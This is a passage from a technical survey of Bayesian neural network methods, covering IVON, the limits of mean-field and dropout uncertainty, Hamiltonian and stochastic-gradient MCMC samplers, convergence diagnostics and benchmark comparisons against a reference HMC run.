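Each step took about twice as long as a step with dropout. Using several weight samples per step makes the gradients less noisy, but memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of samples. For this reason, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, spread the samples across several graphics processors.

### Natural gradients and IVON

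Bayes by Backprop scaled poorly to large networks, partly because it takes badly sized steps. Changing the mean of a weight by 0.1 hardly alters its distribution if the standard deviation is 10, but shifts it by ten standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.01. Natural gradient descent corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse Fisher information matrix of $q$ (*Convergence of projected stochastic natural gradient variational inference*, 2026). For the mean of a Gaussian, this multiplies the gradient by the variance, so uncertain weights take larger steps than well-determined ones.

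An early natural-gradient method that worked on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, needed the squared gradient of every training example separately, which doubled the cost of training. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, avoided this with an algorithm called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). At each step IVON draws weights $w = m + \sigma\varepsilon$ and computes the ordinary gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss there. It then estimates the curvature of the loss from the same gradient:

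$$\hat h = \hat g\,\frac{w - m}{\sigma^2}.$$

To see why this works, suppose the loss is quadratic with its minimum at $m$ and a curvature of 2, and let $\sigma = 0.1$. A draw 0.1 above $m$ has a gradient of 0.2, so $\hat h = 0.2 \times 0.1/0.01 = 2$. Draws 0.05 and 0.15 above $m$ give 0.5 and 4.5, and the average over all draws is exactly 2. Since single estimates are this noisy, and can be negative in general, IVON keeps a running average $h$ in which each new estimate has a weight of about one in 100,000. An extra term in the update keeps $h$ from making the variance negative. With $g$ as the running average of the gradients, $\alpha$ as the learning rate and $\delta$ as the strength of weight decay, the updates are

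$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{g + \delta m}{h + \delta}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N(h+\delta)} .$$

The formula for $\sigma^2$ has the same form as the variance in a diagonal Laplace approximation, except that $h$ is the average curvature across $q$ instead of the curvature at a single point. The update for $m$ closely resembles Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks, so the variances need almost no extra computation.

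On ImageNet, with a network of 26 million weights, IVON did better than both AdamW (a variant of Adam) and stochastic gradient descent:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2 | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 76.6 | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3 | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 draws | 77.5 | 0.869 | 0.022 |

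Nearly all of the gain in accuracy remains when predicting with the mean weights alone, so it comes from training with noisy weights rather than from averaging over the posterior. Shen and colleagues suspect that the noise steers training towards flat regions of the loss. Averaging mainly improves calibration, and multiplies the computation needed for each prediction by the number of weight samples.

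On the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs, Bayes by Backprop had a negative log-likelihood of 0.289, no better than the 0.288 of gradient descent. IVON reached 0.219, which was worse than the 0.198 of an ensemble of five ordinary networks. A mixture of five IVON runs did best, at 0.179.

IVON also trained language models with up to 773 million weights from scratch. The largest had a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW, where lower perplexity means better prediction of the next word. Shen and colleagues describe IVON's computing requirements as nearly identical to Adam's, which was true for a small image classifier, but their language models with 125 and 355 million weights took 23% and 19% longer to train. IVON also worked badly with batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer.

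Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, applied IVON to fine-tuning. LoRA adapts a pretrained model by adding a product of two narrow matrices to each large weight matrix and training only the narrow ones. IVON increased the time per training step by less than 1% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Setting the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest variances to zero after IVON training improved both accuracy and calibration. The results below are averages over six question-answering data sets. BLoB is a version of Bayes by Backprop for LoRA.

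| Method | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 1.74 | 0.187 |
| Laplace with KFAC curvature | 79.2 | 0.55 | 0.082 |
| BLoB | 78.4 | 0.52 | 0.054 |
| IVON | 80.7 | 0.65 | 0.101 |

IVON was the most accurate method, but BLoB and Laplace gave better uncertainty estimates. BLoB and IVON treat the weights as independent, whereas KFAC keeps correlations within each layer, so the quality of the estimates in this test didn't depend on keeping correlations. Later papers, including *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), use IVON as a standard tool.

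### Correlated weights

All these methods normally use the mean-field approximation, in which the weights are independent under $q$. The error this causes is easiest to see when the posterior is exactly Gaussian. Let $\Lambda$ be the inverse of the posterior's covariance matrix. The KL divergence from a factorised Gaussian to the posterior is smallest when the means agree and

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}} .$$

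This is the variance that weight $i$ would have if we knew all the other weights. The true variance also includes the uncertainty that comes from not knowing them.

Take two weights, each with a posterior variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Knowing one weight reduces the variance of the other to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so the fit gives each weight a variance of 0.19. The effect on a prediction depends on which combination of the weights it uses:

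| Prediction | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 1 | 0.19 |
| $w_1 + w_2$ | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| $w_1 - w_2$ | 0.2 | 0.38 |

A mean-field fit can overestimate uncertainty as well as underestimate it. This one underestimates the uncertainty in the sum by a factor of ten and overestimates the uncertainty in the difference by almost a factor of two.

A posterior like this can arise in linear regression. Suppose the model is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with noise of variance 1, and each weight has a prior variance of 1.9. After about five observations at the input $(1, -1)$, the posterior is very close to the one in the table. These observations depend only on the difference between the weights, so they give no information about the sum, which keeps its prior variance of 3.8. The mean-field fit nevertheless gives the sum a variance of 0.38, as if the data had been informative about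 it.

The error grows with the number of correlated weights. For 100 weights with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the variance of their sum is 9,010, but the mean-field fit gives 10.1.

Hinton and van Camp already wondered how much the missing correlations would matter. MacKay had told them that the correlations around an ordinary trained network were significant. They replied that variational training might choose different weights, because the ELBO is lower where the posterior is strongly correlated. A network has many settings of its weights that fit the data about equally well, and training can move towards one where the weights are nearly independent. The two-weight example has only one place to put the Gaussian, so it doesn't show what happens in a network.

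### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Suppose that all the training inputs lie near $-1$ or near $1$. Many different functions fit both clusters but disagree in between, so a model should be less certain at $0$ than at either cluster. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a mean-field Gaussian can't express this in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. For a point $r$ between $p$ and $q$ on certain lines,

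$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)] .$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 at the origin. The theorem covers lines through the origin, and lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles, as long as $r$ is closer to the origin or the plane than $p$ and $q$ are. In experiments, Foong and colleagues found similar behaviour on lines between random points.

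A small network shows why independence causes the problem. Let the hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and let only the output weights be uncertain. If these weights are always in the proportions $1, -2, 1$, the output is a triangular bump that is zero at $-1$ and $1$ and highest at $0$, so uncertainty about its height gives zero variance at the clusters and positive variance between them. If the output weights are instead independent, with variances $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the variance of the output is $0$ at $x=-1$, $v_1$ at $x=0$ and $4v_1 + v_2$ at $x=1$, so the variance at $0$ is at most a quarter of the variance at $1$. The bump returns to zero at $x=1$ only if the weights' contributions cancel there, and independent weights can't cancel reliably. Uncertainty in the input weights loosens the limit somewhat, which is why the bound in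 the general theorem is the sum of the two variances.

Foong and colleagues also checked that the exact posterior doesn't have this limitation. On a data set with two clusters, they compared the mean-field fit of a network with 50 hidden units against a slow but accurate sampling method and against the corresponding infinitely wide network, whose posterior can be computed exactly. Both of these were much less certain between the clusters than near them, but the mean-field fit was as confident between the clusters as at the data. Because the theorem depends only on the family of distributions, a better optimiser or a different prior can't fix this.

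*Liberty or Depth* (2020), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, argues that deep networks don't need complicated distributions over their weights. When a signal passes through several layers, the network multiplies their weights together, and products of independent weights can be correlated. For example, let $v$ have mean 0 and variance 0.9, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ have mean 1 and variance $1/9$, all independent. The two-layer linear network $v(u_1x_1 + u_2x_2)$ has effective weights $vu_1$ and $vu_2$. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum has variance 3.8 and their difference has variance 0.2, as in the posterior that a single layer of independent weights failed to match.

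Foong and colleagues agree that depth removes the limit in principle. They prove that a ReLU network with two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights can simultaneously approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function as closely as we like. The disagreement is about whether training finds these weights. In their experiments, maximising the ELBO in deeper networks could still lead to too little uncertainty between clusters. Shen and colleagues show an example where IVON handles the gap well, but there is no theorem for predicting when the failure will occur.

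### Very wide networks

In *Wide mean-field Bayesian neural networks ignore the data* (2022), Beau Coker and colleagues proved that with activations like tanh, which satisfy $\psi(-a) = -\psi(a)$, the predictions of the mean-field fit with the highest ELBO approach those of the prior as the network gets wider.

A short calculation shows the reason. Take the network $\sum_k w_k \tanh(u_k x)$ with $K$ hidden units, where each $u_k$ has a prior variance of 1 and each $w_k$ a prior variance of $1/K$. Let $m_k$ and $n_k$ be the means of $w_k$ and $u_k$ under $q$. The average of $\tanh(u_k)$ is zero if $n_k = 0$ and never larger in size than $|n_k|$. The average output at $x = 1$ is therefore at most $\sum_k |m_k n_k|$. But the KL cost of these means is at least $\tfrac12\sum_k (K m_k^2 + n_k^2)$, which is at least $\sqrt{K}\sum_k|m_kn_k|$. It follows that

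$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f(1)]\big| \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\sqrt K} .$$

Suppose we observe $y = 1$ at $x = 1$ a hundred times, with noise of variance 1. The KL divergence of the best $q$ from the prior is at most the gain in expected log-likelihood over using the prior itself as $q$, and that gain can be at most about 70. With a million hidden units, the mean-field prediction at $x = 1$ is therefore at most 0.07, while the exact posterior predicts about 0.98. The exact posterior can change the function with only a small KL divergence from the prior by making $w_k$ and $u_k$ depend on each other, which the mean-field approximation rules out.

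The calculation fails for ReLU units, because the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_k)$ is about 0.4 even under the prior. Small shifts in the output weights alone can move the average output to 1 while adding about 3 to the KL term, at any width. The networks that Shen and colleagues trained on photographs use ReLU, so their results don't conflict with the theorem.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that theory of this kind had led people to think variational learning couldn't work for large networks, and they present IVON as evidence that it can. But *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that distributions which are too simple have "little to no advantage" over a single trained network. IVON's calibration on ImageNet is evidence against the strong form of this claim, though the claim fits the older results with Bayes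 by Backprop better.

### Dropout at prediction time

At each training step, dropout sets each hidden unit to zero with probability $p$. People normally switch it off after training, but in 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network many times on the same input, and using the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. This method, Monte Carlo dropout, became very popular because it needs no extra weights and works with any network trained with dropout.

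They justified it as variational inference. Each dropout pattern gives a different set of weights, so dropout defines a distribution $q$ in which the weights out of a unit are either all at their trained values or all zero. Training with dropout and weight decay approximately maximises the ELBO. Foong and colleagues point out that the objective is not strictly an ELBO. A distribution that puts positive probability on single points has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, so the derivation has to smooth $q$ or drop an infinite constant.

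In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shen and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout reduced the calibration error from 0.040 with gradient descent to 0.008, the same as IVON. But Foong and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, the variance under dropout is a convex function of the input. Between two clusters of data, the variance therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at the clusters, which is a tighter limit than the one for mean-field Gaussians.

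A more basic objection, which Ian Osband raised in 2016, is that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. A weight with trained value $w$ has a variance of $w^2p(1-p)$ under dropout, a formula that doesn't contain the number of examples. Suppose 100 hidden units each output 1 at $x = 1$, half of them drop out at random, and we observe $y = 2$ there many times with noise of variance 1. If the output weights are equal and add up to $W$, the average squared error, apart from the noise, is

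$$\Big(2 - \frac{W}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{W^2}{400} .$$

This is smallest at $W \approx 3.96$, where the output has a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Under a wide prior, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.2 after 25 observations, 0.1 after 100 and 0.001 after a million. The dropout standard deviation stays at 0.20 throughout. It would be smaller with more hidden units, so it depends on the architecture and the dropout rate rather than the amount of data.

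Despite this objection, the spread can shrink in some cases. If one fits the dropout rate along with the weights, more data lowers the rate. Even with a fixed rate, a deeper network could in principle have weights that give almost no variance at the training inputs, because the theorem on two hidden layers also covers dropout. This is impossible at any depth if dropout also applies to the inputs. Foong and colleagues give an example in which such a network can't be certain at two points where its average predictions are very different.

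Whether this matters depends on the use. Blundell and colleagues tested Bayes by Backprop on a task in which an agent repeatedly decides whether to eat a mushroom. For each decision, the agent draws two networks from $q$, averages their predictions of the reward for each action, and takes the action with the higher average. Eating a poisonous mushroom loses the agent 15 points on average. The agent tried both options from the start and soon chose almost perfectly, because its uncertainty fell as it learned. An agent whose uncertainty stayed fixed would still sometimes choose the worse option, however long it had been learning, when the difference in value between the two was small compared with the spread of its predictions.

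## How can weights be sampled from the posterior?

Sampling methods draw many weight settings from the posterior and average the predictions of the resulting networks. They assume no shape for the posterior, whereas variational inference and the Laplace approximation fix its shape in advance, so more computing time can't correct a wrong shape. The difficulty is drawing the samples without knowing the evidence $p(D)$.

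Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does this with a random walk. In its simplest form, the Metropolis algorithm of 1953, the computer proposes a small random change from the current weights $w$ to new weights $w'$. It accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(D\mid w')\,p(w')/p(D)}{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)/p(D)}\right)$$

and otherwise stays at $w$ and counts it again. The evidence cancels. In the one-weight example where $w = 3$ is 90 times as probable as $w = -1$, the chain always accepts a proposed move from $-1$ to $3$, but accepts the reverse move only once in 90 times. The two flows balance when the chain spends 90 times as long at $3$, as the posterior requires.

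This random walk is slow in high dimensions. Suppose there are 10,000 independent weights, each with a posterior variance of 1. Changing every weight by about $s$ lowers the log posterior by $10{,}000\,s^2/2$ on average, so $s$ must be about 0.01 for the chain to accept many proposals. At that step size, the chain takes about 10,000 accepted steps to move a weight by about 1. In his talk *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) calls such updates "hopelessly slow" for all but toy networks.

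### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which physicists introduced in 1987, uses gradients to propose distant points that the chain is still likely to accept. Neal applied it to small neural networks in his 1995 doctoral thesis. The method treats the weights as the position of a ball on the surface of the training loss, $U(w) = -\log[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)]$. Each update has three steps:

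1. Draw a momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian, with one entry for each weight.
2. Simulate the ball's motion with many "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$:
$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w).$$
3. Compute the energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac12\|r\|^2$ at both ends of the path. Accept the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise keep the old weights.

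An exact simulation would conserve $H$, so the sampler would accept every proposal. The leapfrog steps introduce an error, which the accept-reject test corrects. For one weight with a standard Gaussian posterior, six steps of size 0.5 from $w = 1$ and $r = 1$ move the weight to $-0.88$. $H$ starts at 1, stays between 0.97 and 1.03, and ends at 0.993. Because $H$ ends lower than it started, the sampler accepts the move with certainty. Neal found similar behaviour in an image classifier with 239,370 weights, where the error in $H$ oscillated within a few tenths over 100 steps.

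In a direction where the posterior has standard deviation $s$, the simulation diverges if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2s$. The narrowest direction therefore limits the step size, and the widest determines how many steps the ball needs to cross the posterior. Neal estimates a separate step size for each weight. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a widely used version of HMC, sets the length of each path by stopping when it starts to turn back.

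Most of the computation goes into the gradient. $U$ is a sum over all the training examples, so every leapfrog step takes a full pass over the data. To predict whether molecules cause a biological response, Neal sampled a network with 17,457 weights. He ran 4,000 updates of 2,500 leapfrog steps each, or 10 million passes over 3,000 molecules, which took ten hours on one graphics processor. Sampling the classifier with 239,370 weights took 100,000 passes over 45,000 photographs and lasted 11 days. In 2021, a study of HMC on larger networks used 512 specialised processors.

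Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, state that the computation needed for an independent sample grows roughly as $d^{5/4}$ for $d$ weights. To reduce it, they first fit a mean-field approximation, then sample only the weights that contribute most to the variance of the output and hold the rest fixed. In a network that learns to solve a fluid equation, 28,214 of 172,401 weights accounted for 90% of the estimated variance. The formula implies a nearly tenfold saving from sampling only those weights, but the measured saving was little more than twofold, because sampling takes fewer steps but each gradient still requires a pass through the whole network.

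### Sampling with minibatches

In 2011 Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which replaces the full pass with a random batch of $n$ of the $N$ examples:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(w) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\Big) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z .$$

Here $z$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise for every weight. Without $z$, this would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a penalty on large weights. If we kept $z$ but used the full data set, it would be HMC with a single leapfrog step of size $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and no accept-reject test. The random choice of batch adds noise proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the noise from $z$ is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and so dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small. Welling and Teh therefore let $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero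 during the run. In practice, people often stop shrinking it at a small constant value.

Stochastic-gradient HMC, which Tianqi Chen, Emily Fox and Carlos Guestrin proposed in 2014, keeps the momentum. Noisy gradients would give the ball random kicks and steadily raise its energy, so the method adds friction:

$$v \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,v - \eta\,\nabla\tilde U(w) + \sqrt{2(\alpha-\hat\beta)\,\eta}\;z, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v .$$

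Here $\nabla\tilde U$ is the minibatch estimate of the gradient, $\eta$ sets the step size, $\alpha$ is the friction, and $\hat\beta$ is an estimate of the noise already present from minibatch sampling.

Both methods tend to stay near one mode. Ruqi Zhang and colleagues proposed cyclical step sizes in 2020 to help the chain move between modes. The step size starts large, falls along a cosine curve almost to zero, then jumps back up. The sampler collects weights only while the steps are small. Each cycle contributes the same number of samples, so a mode's share of the samples depends on how often the large steps lead to it, which may not match its posterior probability.

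### Three sources of error

Without the accept-reject test, the result has three errors: a bias from the finite step size, a bias from minibatch noise, and random error from having too few independent samples. They pull against one another, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose there are 10,000 observations of $w$, each with noise of variance 1, and the prior is flat. The exact posterior variance is $1/10{,}000$. Run SGLD with batches of 100 and step size $\varepsilon = c/10{,}000$. The samples settle into a distribution whose variance is the exact one multiplied by

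$$\frac{1+25c}{1-c/4}.$$

The denominator comes from the step size, and the $25c$ in the numerator comes from the batches. At $c = 0.04$, the step size adds 1% to the variance, but the batch noise doubles it. Reducing $c$ to 0.0004 brings the total error down to 1%. The influence of the chain's starting point then takes about 5,000 steps to fade, instead of 50, so a run of the same length contains far fewer independent samples.

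Those 5,000 steps amount to 50 passes over the data. With full gradients, $c = 0.04$ also gives an error of 1%, and the chain also needs 50 passes to become nearly independent of its starting point. In this example, minibatches save computation only if a larger bias is acceptable.

One way to reduce the batch noise is to compute the full gradient once at some reference weights and use batches only to estimate how the gradient at the current weights differs from it. In the example, that difference is the same for every observation, so the noise disappears. In a neural network, the noise returns as the chain moves away from the reference weights.

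Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce minibatch noise by changing the order of the batches. They divide the data into batches at random, take one step with each, then go through the same batches in reverse. Every example appears once in each direction, so much of the noise cancels. They prove that the bias then falls with the square of the step size, as it does for a good sampler with full gradients. With independently drawn batches, the bias falls only in proportion to the step size. The proof assumes a log-concave posterior, which neural networks usually lack.

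### Sampling weights and activations in turn

Gibbs sampling, which Hinton and Sejnowski used for Boltzmann machines, has no step size and rejects nothing. It doesn't work directly for the weights of an ordinary network, because the distribution of one layer's weights given the others has no simple form. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, get around this by adding a little Gaussian noise to the number that enters each unit (the pre-activation) and to the number that leaves it. These numbers become hidden states, and the sampler draws them along with the weights:

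- Given the hidden states, each layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution, because predicting a layer's noisy pre-activations from its inputs is Bayesian linear regression.
- Given everything else, the outputs of a layer's units on one training example also have a Gaussian distribution.
- Each pre-activation has a one-dimensional distribution of its own. For a ReLU, it has two Gaussian pieces, like the posterior over a single ReLU weight.

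The sampler must store every hidden state for every training example. One test network has 50 inputs, 10 hidden units and 521 weights, and with 2,084 examples the sampler must store 41,680 numbers in addition to the weights.

The noise also changes the model, because it passes into the next layer and affects the output, whereas McDonald and Barron's auxiliary variables leave the posterior over the weights unchanged. Reducing the noise brings the model closer to the ordinary network, but the weights and hidden states then nearly determine each other, so the chain hardly moves.

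Piccioli and colleagues compared this Gibbs sampler with HMC on 72 synthetic data sets, giving each run five and a half hours. When HMC on the ordinary posterior reached equilibrium, it took 130 seconds on average, compared with 3,200 for the Gibbs sampler, but it reached equilibrium about 20% less often. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, HMC reached equilibrium in about 100 seconds and the Gibbs sampler in 800, although HMC had needed extensive tuning beforehand.

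### Many chains from trained networks

Finding the region of high probability can be harder than moving around inside it. In 2024 experiments on small networks, Sommer and colleagues found that HMC with fixed settings produced chains that beat a linear model only 1% of the time. With ReLU units, many chains got stuck near their starting points. They proposed training several networks in the ordinary way, as for a deep ensemble, and starting a chain from each.

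Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, combined this idea with a faster sampler. Their method, MILE, simulates

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I-uu^\top)\Big(\frac{\nabla\log p(w\mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \kappa\,dB\Big),$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1, $dB$ is random noise and $\kappa$ is its strength. The matrix $I - uu^\top$ removes any push along $u$, so the weights move at constant speed, and the gradient and the noise can only turn them. With infinitely small steps, the long-run distribution is the posterior whatever the value of $\kappa$.

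Each MILE chain takes 50,000 steps for tuning and burn-in, then 10,000 for sampling. Each step needs two gradients, so a chain needs 120,000 gradients in total, compared with about 1.1 million for NUTS on the larger problems. MILE has no accept-reject test, but adjusts the step size to keep the energy error small. The table gives times in minutes for networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, and the sampling times do not include training time.

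| Data set | Training | Sampling with NUTS | Sampling with MILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 |
| Bike rentals | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 |
| Concrete strength | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| Building energy | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Protein structure | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

MILE still uses the full data set for every gradient. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a minibatch version, which adds no noise beyond that of the batches. This works if the batch noise is equally strong in every direction, which it usually isn't. On a stretched Gaussian in ten dimensions, the bias score was 0.003 with equal noise and 0.245 with unequal noise. Keeping a running estimate of the noise in each weight's gradient, and rescaling the weights to make the noise roughly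 equal, cut the score to 0.038. SGLD and stochastic-gradient HMC scored about 0.185 under the same noise.

In large networks, this sampler could still suddenly diverge. The final version, pSMILE, therefore undoes any step whose energy error is above the 98th percentile predicted from recent errors. This rule keeps the chain out of regions of very low probability, but unlike an accept-reject test, it doesn't make the chain's long-run distribution equal to the posterior. With this rule, the sampler ran on ResNet-18 and on an image model with 22 million weights.

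Paulin and colleagues also start from trained networks, but they sample from a narrower distribution than the posterior. After 20 passes of training, they add a penalty $\|w-w^*\|^2/(2\rho^2)$ on the distance from the trained weights $w^*$, with $\rho^2 = 0.02$, and then sample for 40 passes. The chains mix well, partly because they have less to explore. If the prior variance is 1, a direction in weight space that the data don't constrain has variance 1 under the posterior and about 0.02 under the penalised distribution.

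Sommer and Rügamer conclude from such results that sampling now takes roughly as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. The published figures broadly support this. In the table, MILE's sampling takes between 0.95 and 4 times as long as training, and Paulin and colleagues use twice as many passes for sampling as for training. But the number of sampling steps was chosen in advance and may not be enough to explore the posterior.

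Much of the computation has also moved to prediction. The ResNet-18 experiment kept 100 samples from each of eight chains, for a total of 800 networks that take up about 36 gigabytes. Every prediction runs all 800. Sommer and Rügamer say that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as it does with an ordinary network. They regard this as the main practical bottleneck and want researchers to find ways to compress the samples into a smaller set.

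### The case for dropping the accept-reject test

The test is harder to pass in larger networks because the energy error adds up over all the weights. Suppose each weight contributes 0.001 to the error on average, independently of the others. With 1,000 weights, the total averages 1, and the sampler accepts about half of its proposals. With the 11.2 million weights of ResNet-18, the total averages 11,200, and the sampler accepts almost none. The average error shrinks with the fourth power of the step size, so steps about ten times smaller would restore the acceptance rate, but a path of the same length would need about ten times as many steps. The test also takes a full pass over the data, which removes the computational savings of minibatches.

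Skipping the Metropolis test can introduce only a small bias. If every weight has an independent standard Gaussian posterior, HMC without the test makes each weight's variance 6.7% too large with steps of 0.5, and 1.6% too large with steps of 0.25. These percentages don't depend on the number of weights. Sommer and Rügamer argue that, at sensible step sizes, this bias is smaller than the errors from a poor starting point and from too few samples. In their view, computing time is better used to run more chains.

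The argument is convincing for the step-size error, which one can check by halving the step and comparing the results. Paulin and colleagues did this for a logistic regression model, using the same random numbers in both runs. The argument is weaker for minibatch noise, which caused the much larger bias in the SGLD example.

### Can anyone tell whether a chain has converged?

Critics object that practitioners can never be sure a sampler has reached its long-run distribution. Sommer and Rügamer accept this, but reply that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks with a realistic amount of computation, and that they aim for a better approximation than the alternatives rather than an exact one.

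The accept-reject test ensures that a chain would converge to the posterior if it ran forever, but it doesn't guarantee that 10,000 steps are enough. Without the test, some bias would remain however long the chain ran. A larger problem for short chains that start from trained networks is that each mode may receive the wrong share of the samples. Suppose one group of modes has 90% of the posterior probability and another has 10%, and training finds each group half the time. If the chains never cross between the groups, the samples will be split evenly, with or without the test.

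The usual diagnostic, $\hat R$, compares the variation within each chain with the variation across all of them, and a value near 1 suggests convergence. Chains in different symmetric copies of one mode have different weights even if they give the same predictions, so $\hat R$ is uninformative for weights. For predictions, it can suggest convergence when the chains have not converged. Piccioli and colleagues started two chains at random on a problem with a known solution. Both got stuck at the same error, well above the correct one, and $\hat R$ fell close to 1.

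They detected the failure with a stricter test. They drew weights from the prior and used the network with those weights to generate the training labels. Those weights are then an exact sample from the posterior, so a chain that starts there is already at equilibrium. A second chain, started elsewhere, can't have converged until its error matches that of the first. In another run, which did converge, a common check based on the gradient of the log posterior indicated convergence after 20 steps and $\hat R$ after 60,000, but the chain passed this test only after about 100,000. The test only works when the labels come from a known network, so it can show that a sampler fails on synthetic data but can't confirm that a run on real data has converged.

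## How close do the approximations come to the true posterior?

Measuring how close an approximation comes to the true posterior requires the posterior itself, which nobody has for a network of practical size. Of two variational fits to the same model, the one with the higher ELBO is closer to the posterior in KL divergence, but the distance itself also depends on the evidence, which is unknown. Scores on held-out data don't measure this distance either, because a poor approximation may predict better than the exact posterior if the prior or the likelihood suits the task badly.

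The remaining option is to run a trusted sampler for far longer than anyone would in practice and use its samples as a stand-in for the posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) did this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which proposes each sample by simulating motion with momentum, then accepts or rejects it.

### The reference run

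Their main network was ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights. They changed it to make the posterior well defined and easier to sample. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so they replaced it with a method that treats each image separately. They also used a smooth activation instead of ReLU, which raised the acceptance rate, and trained without randomly altered copies of the images.

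The training set was 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, which divide evenly among the experiment's 512 specialised processors (TPUs). Each HMC update took 70,248 leapfrog steps, each needing the gradient over all the images, and lasted about an hour. The experiment ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 updates of each and kept the next 240, giving 720 samples. This took over 60 million passes over the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training of the same network.

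They repeated the procedure on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, and drew 120 samples. On IMDB film reviews, they drew 1,200 samples from a network that labels a review positive or negative. For five small regression tasks, they used one chain and a network with 50 hidden units.

Two scores measure how closely a method's predictions match those of HMC. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images. If HMC gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and another method gives 0.8 and 0.2, the two agree on "cat" and their total variation for that image is 0.2.

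The table shows results for CIFAR-10, including a version of the test set with blur, noise and other corruptions. The agreement and total variation in the first row compare one HMC chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Agreement, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 80.9 |
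| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4 | 92.0 | 0.109 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Single trained network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

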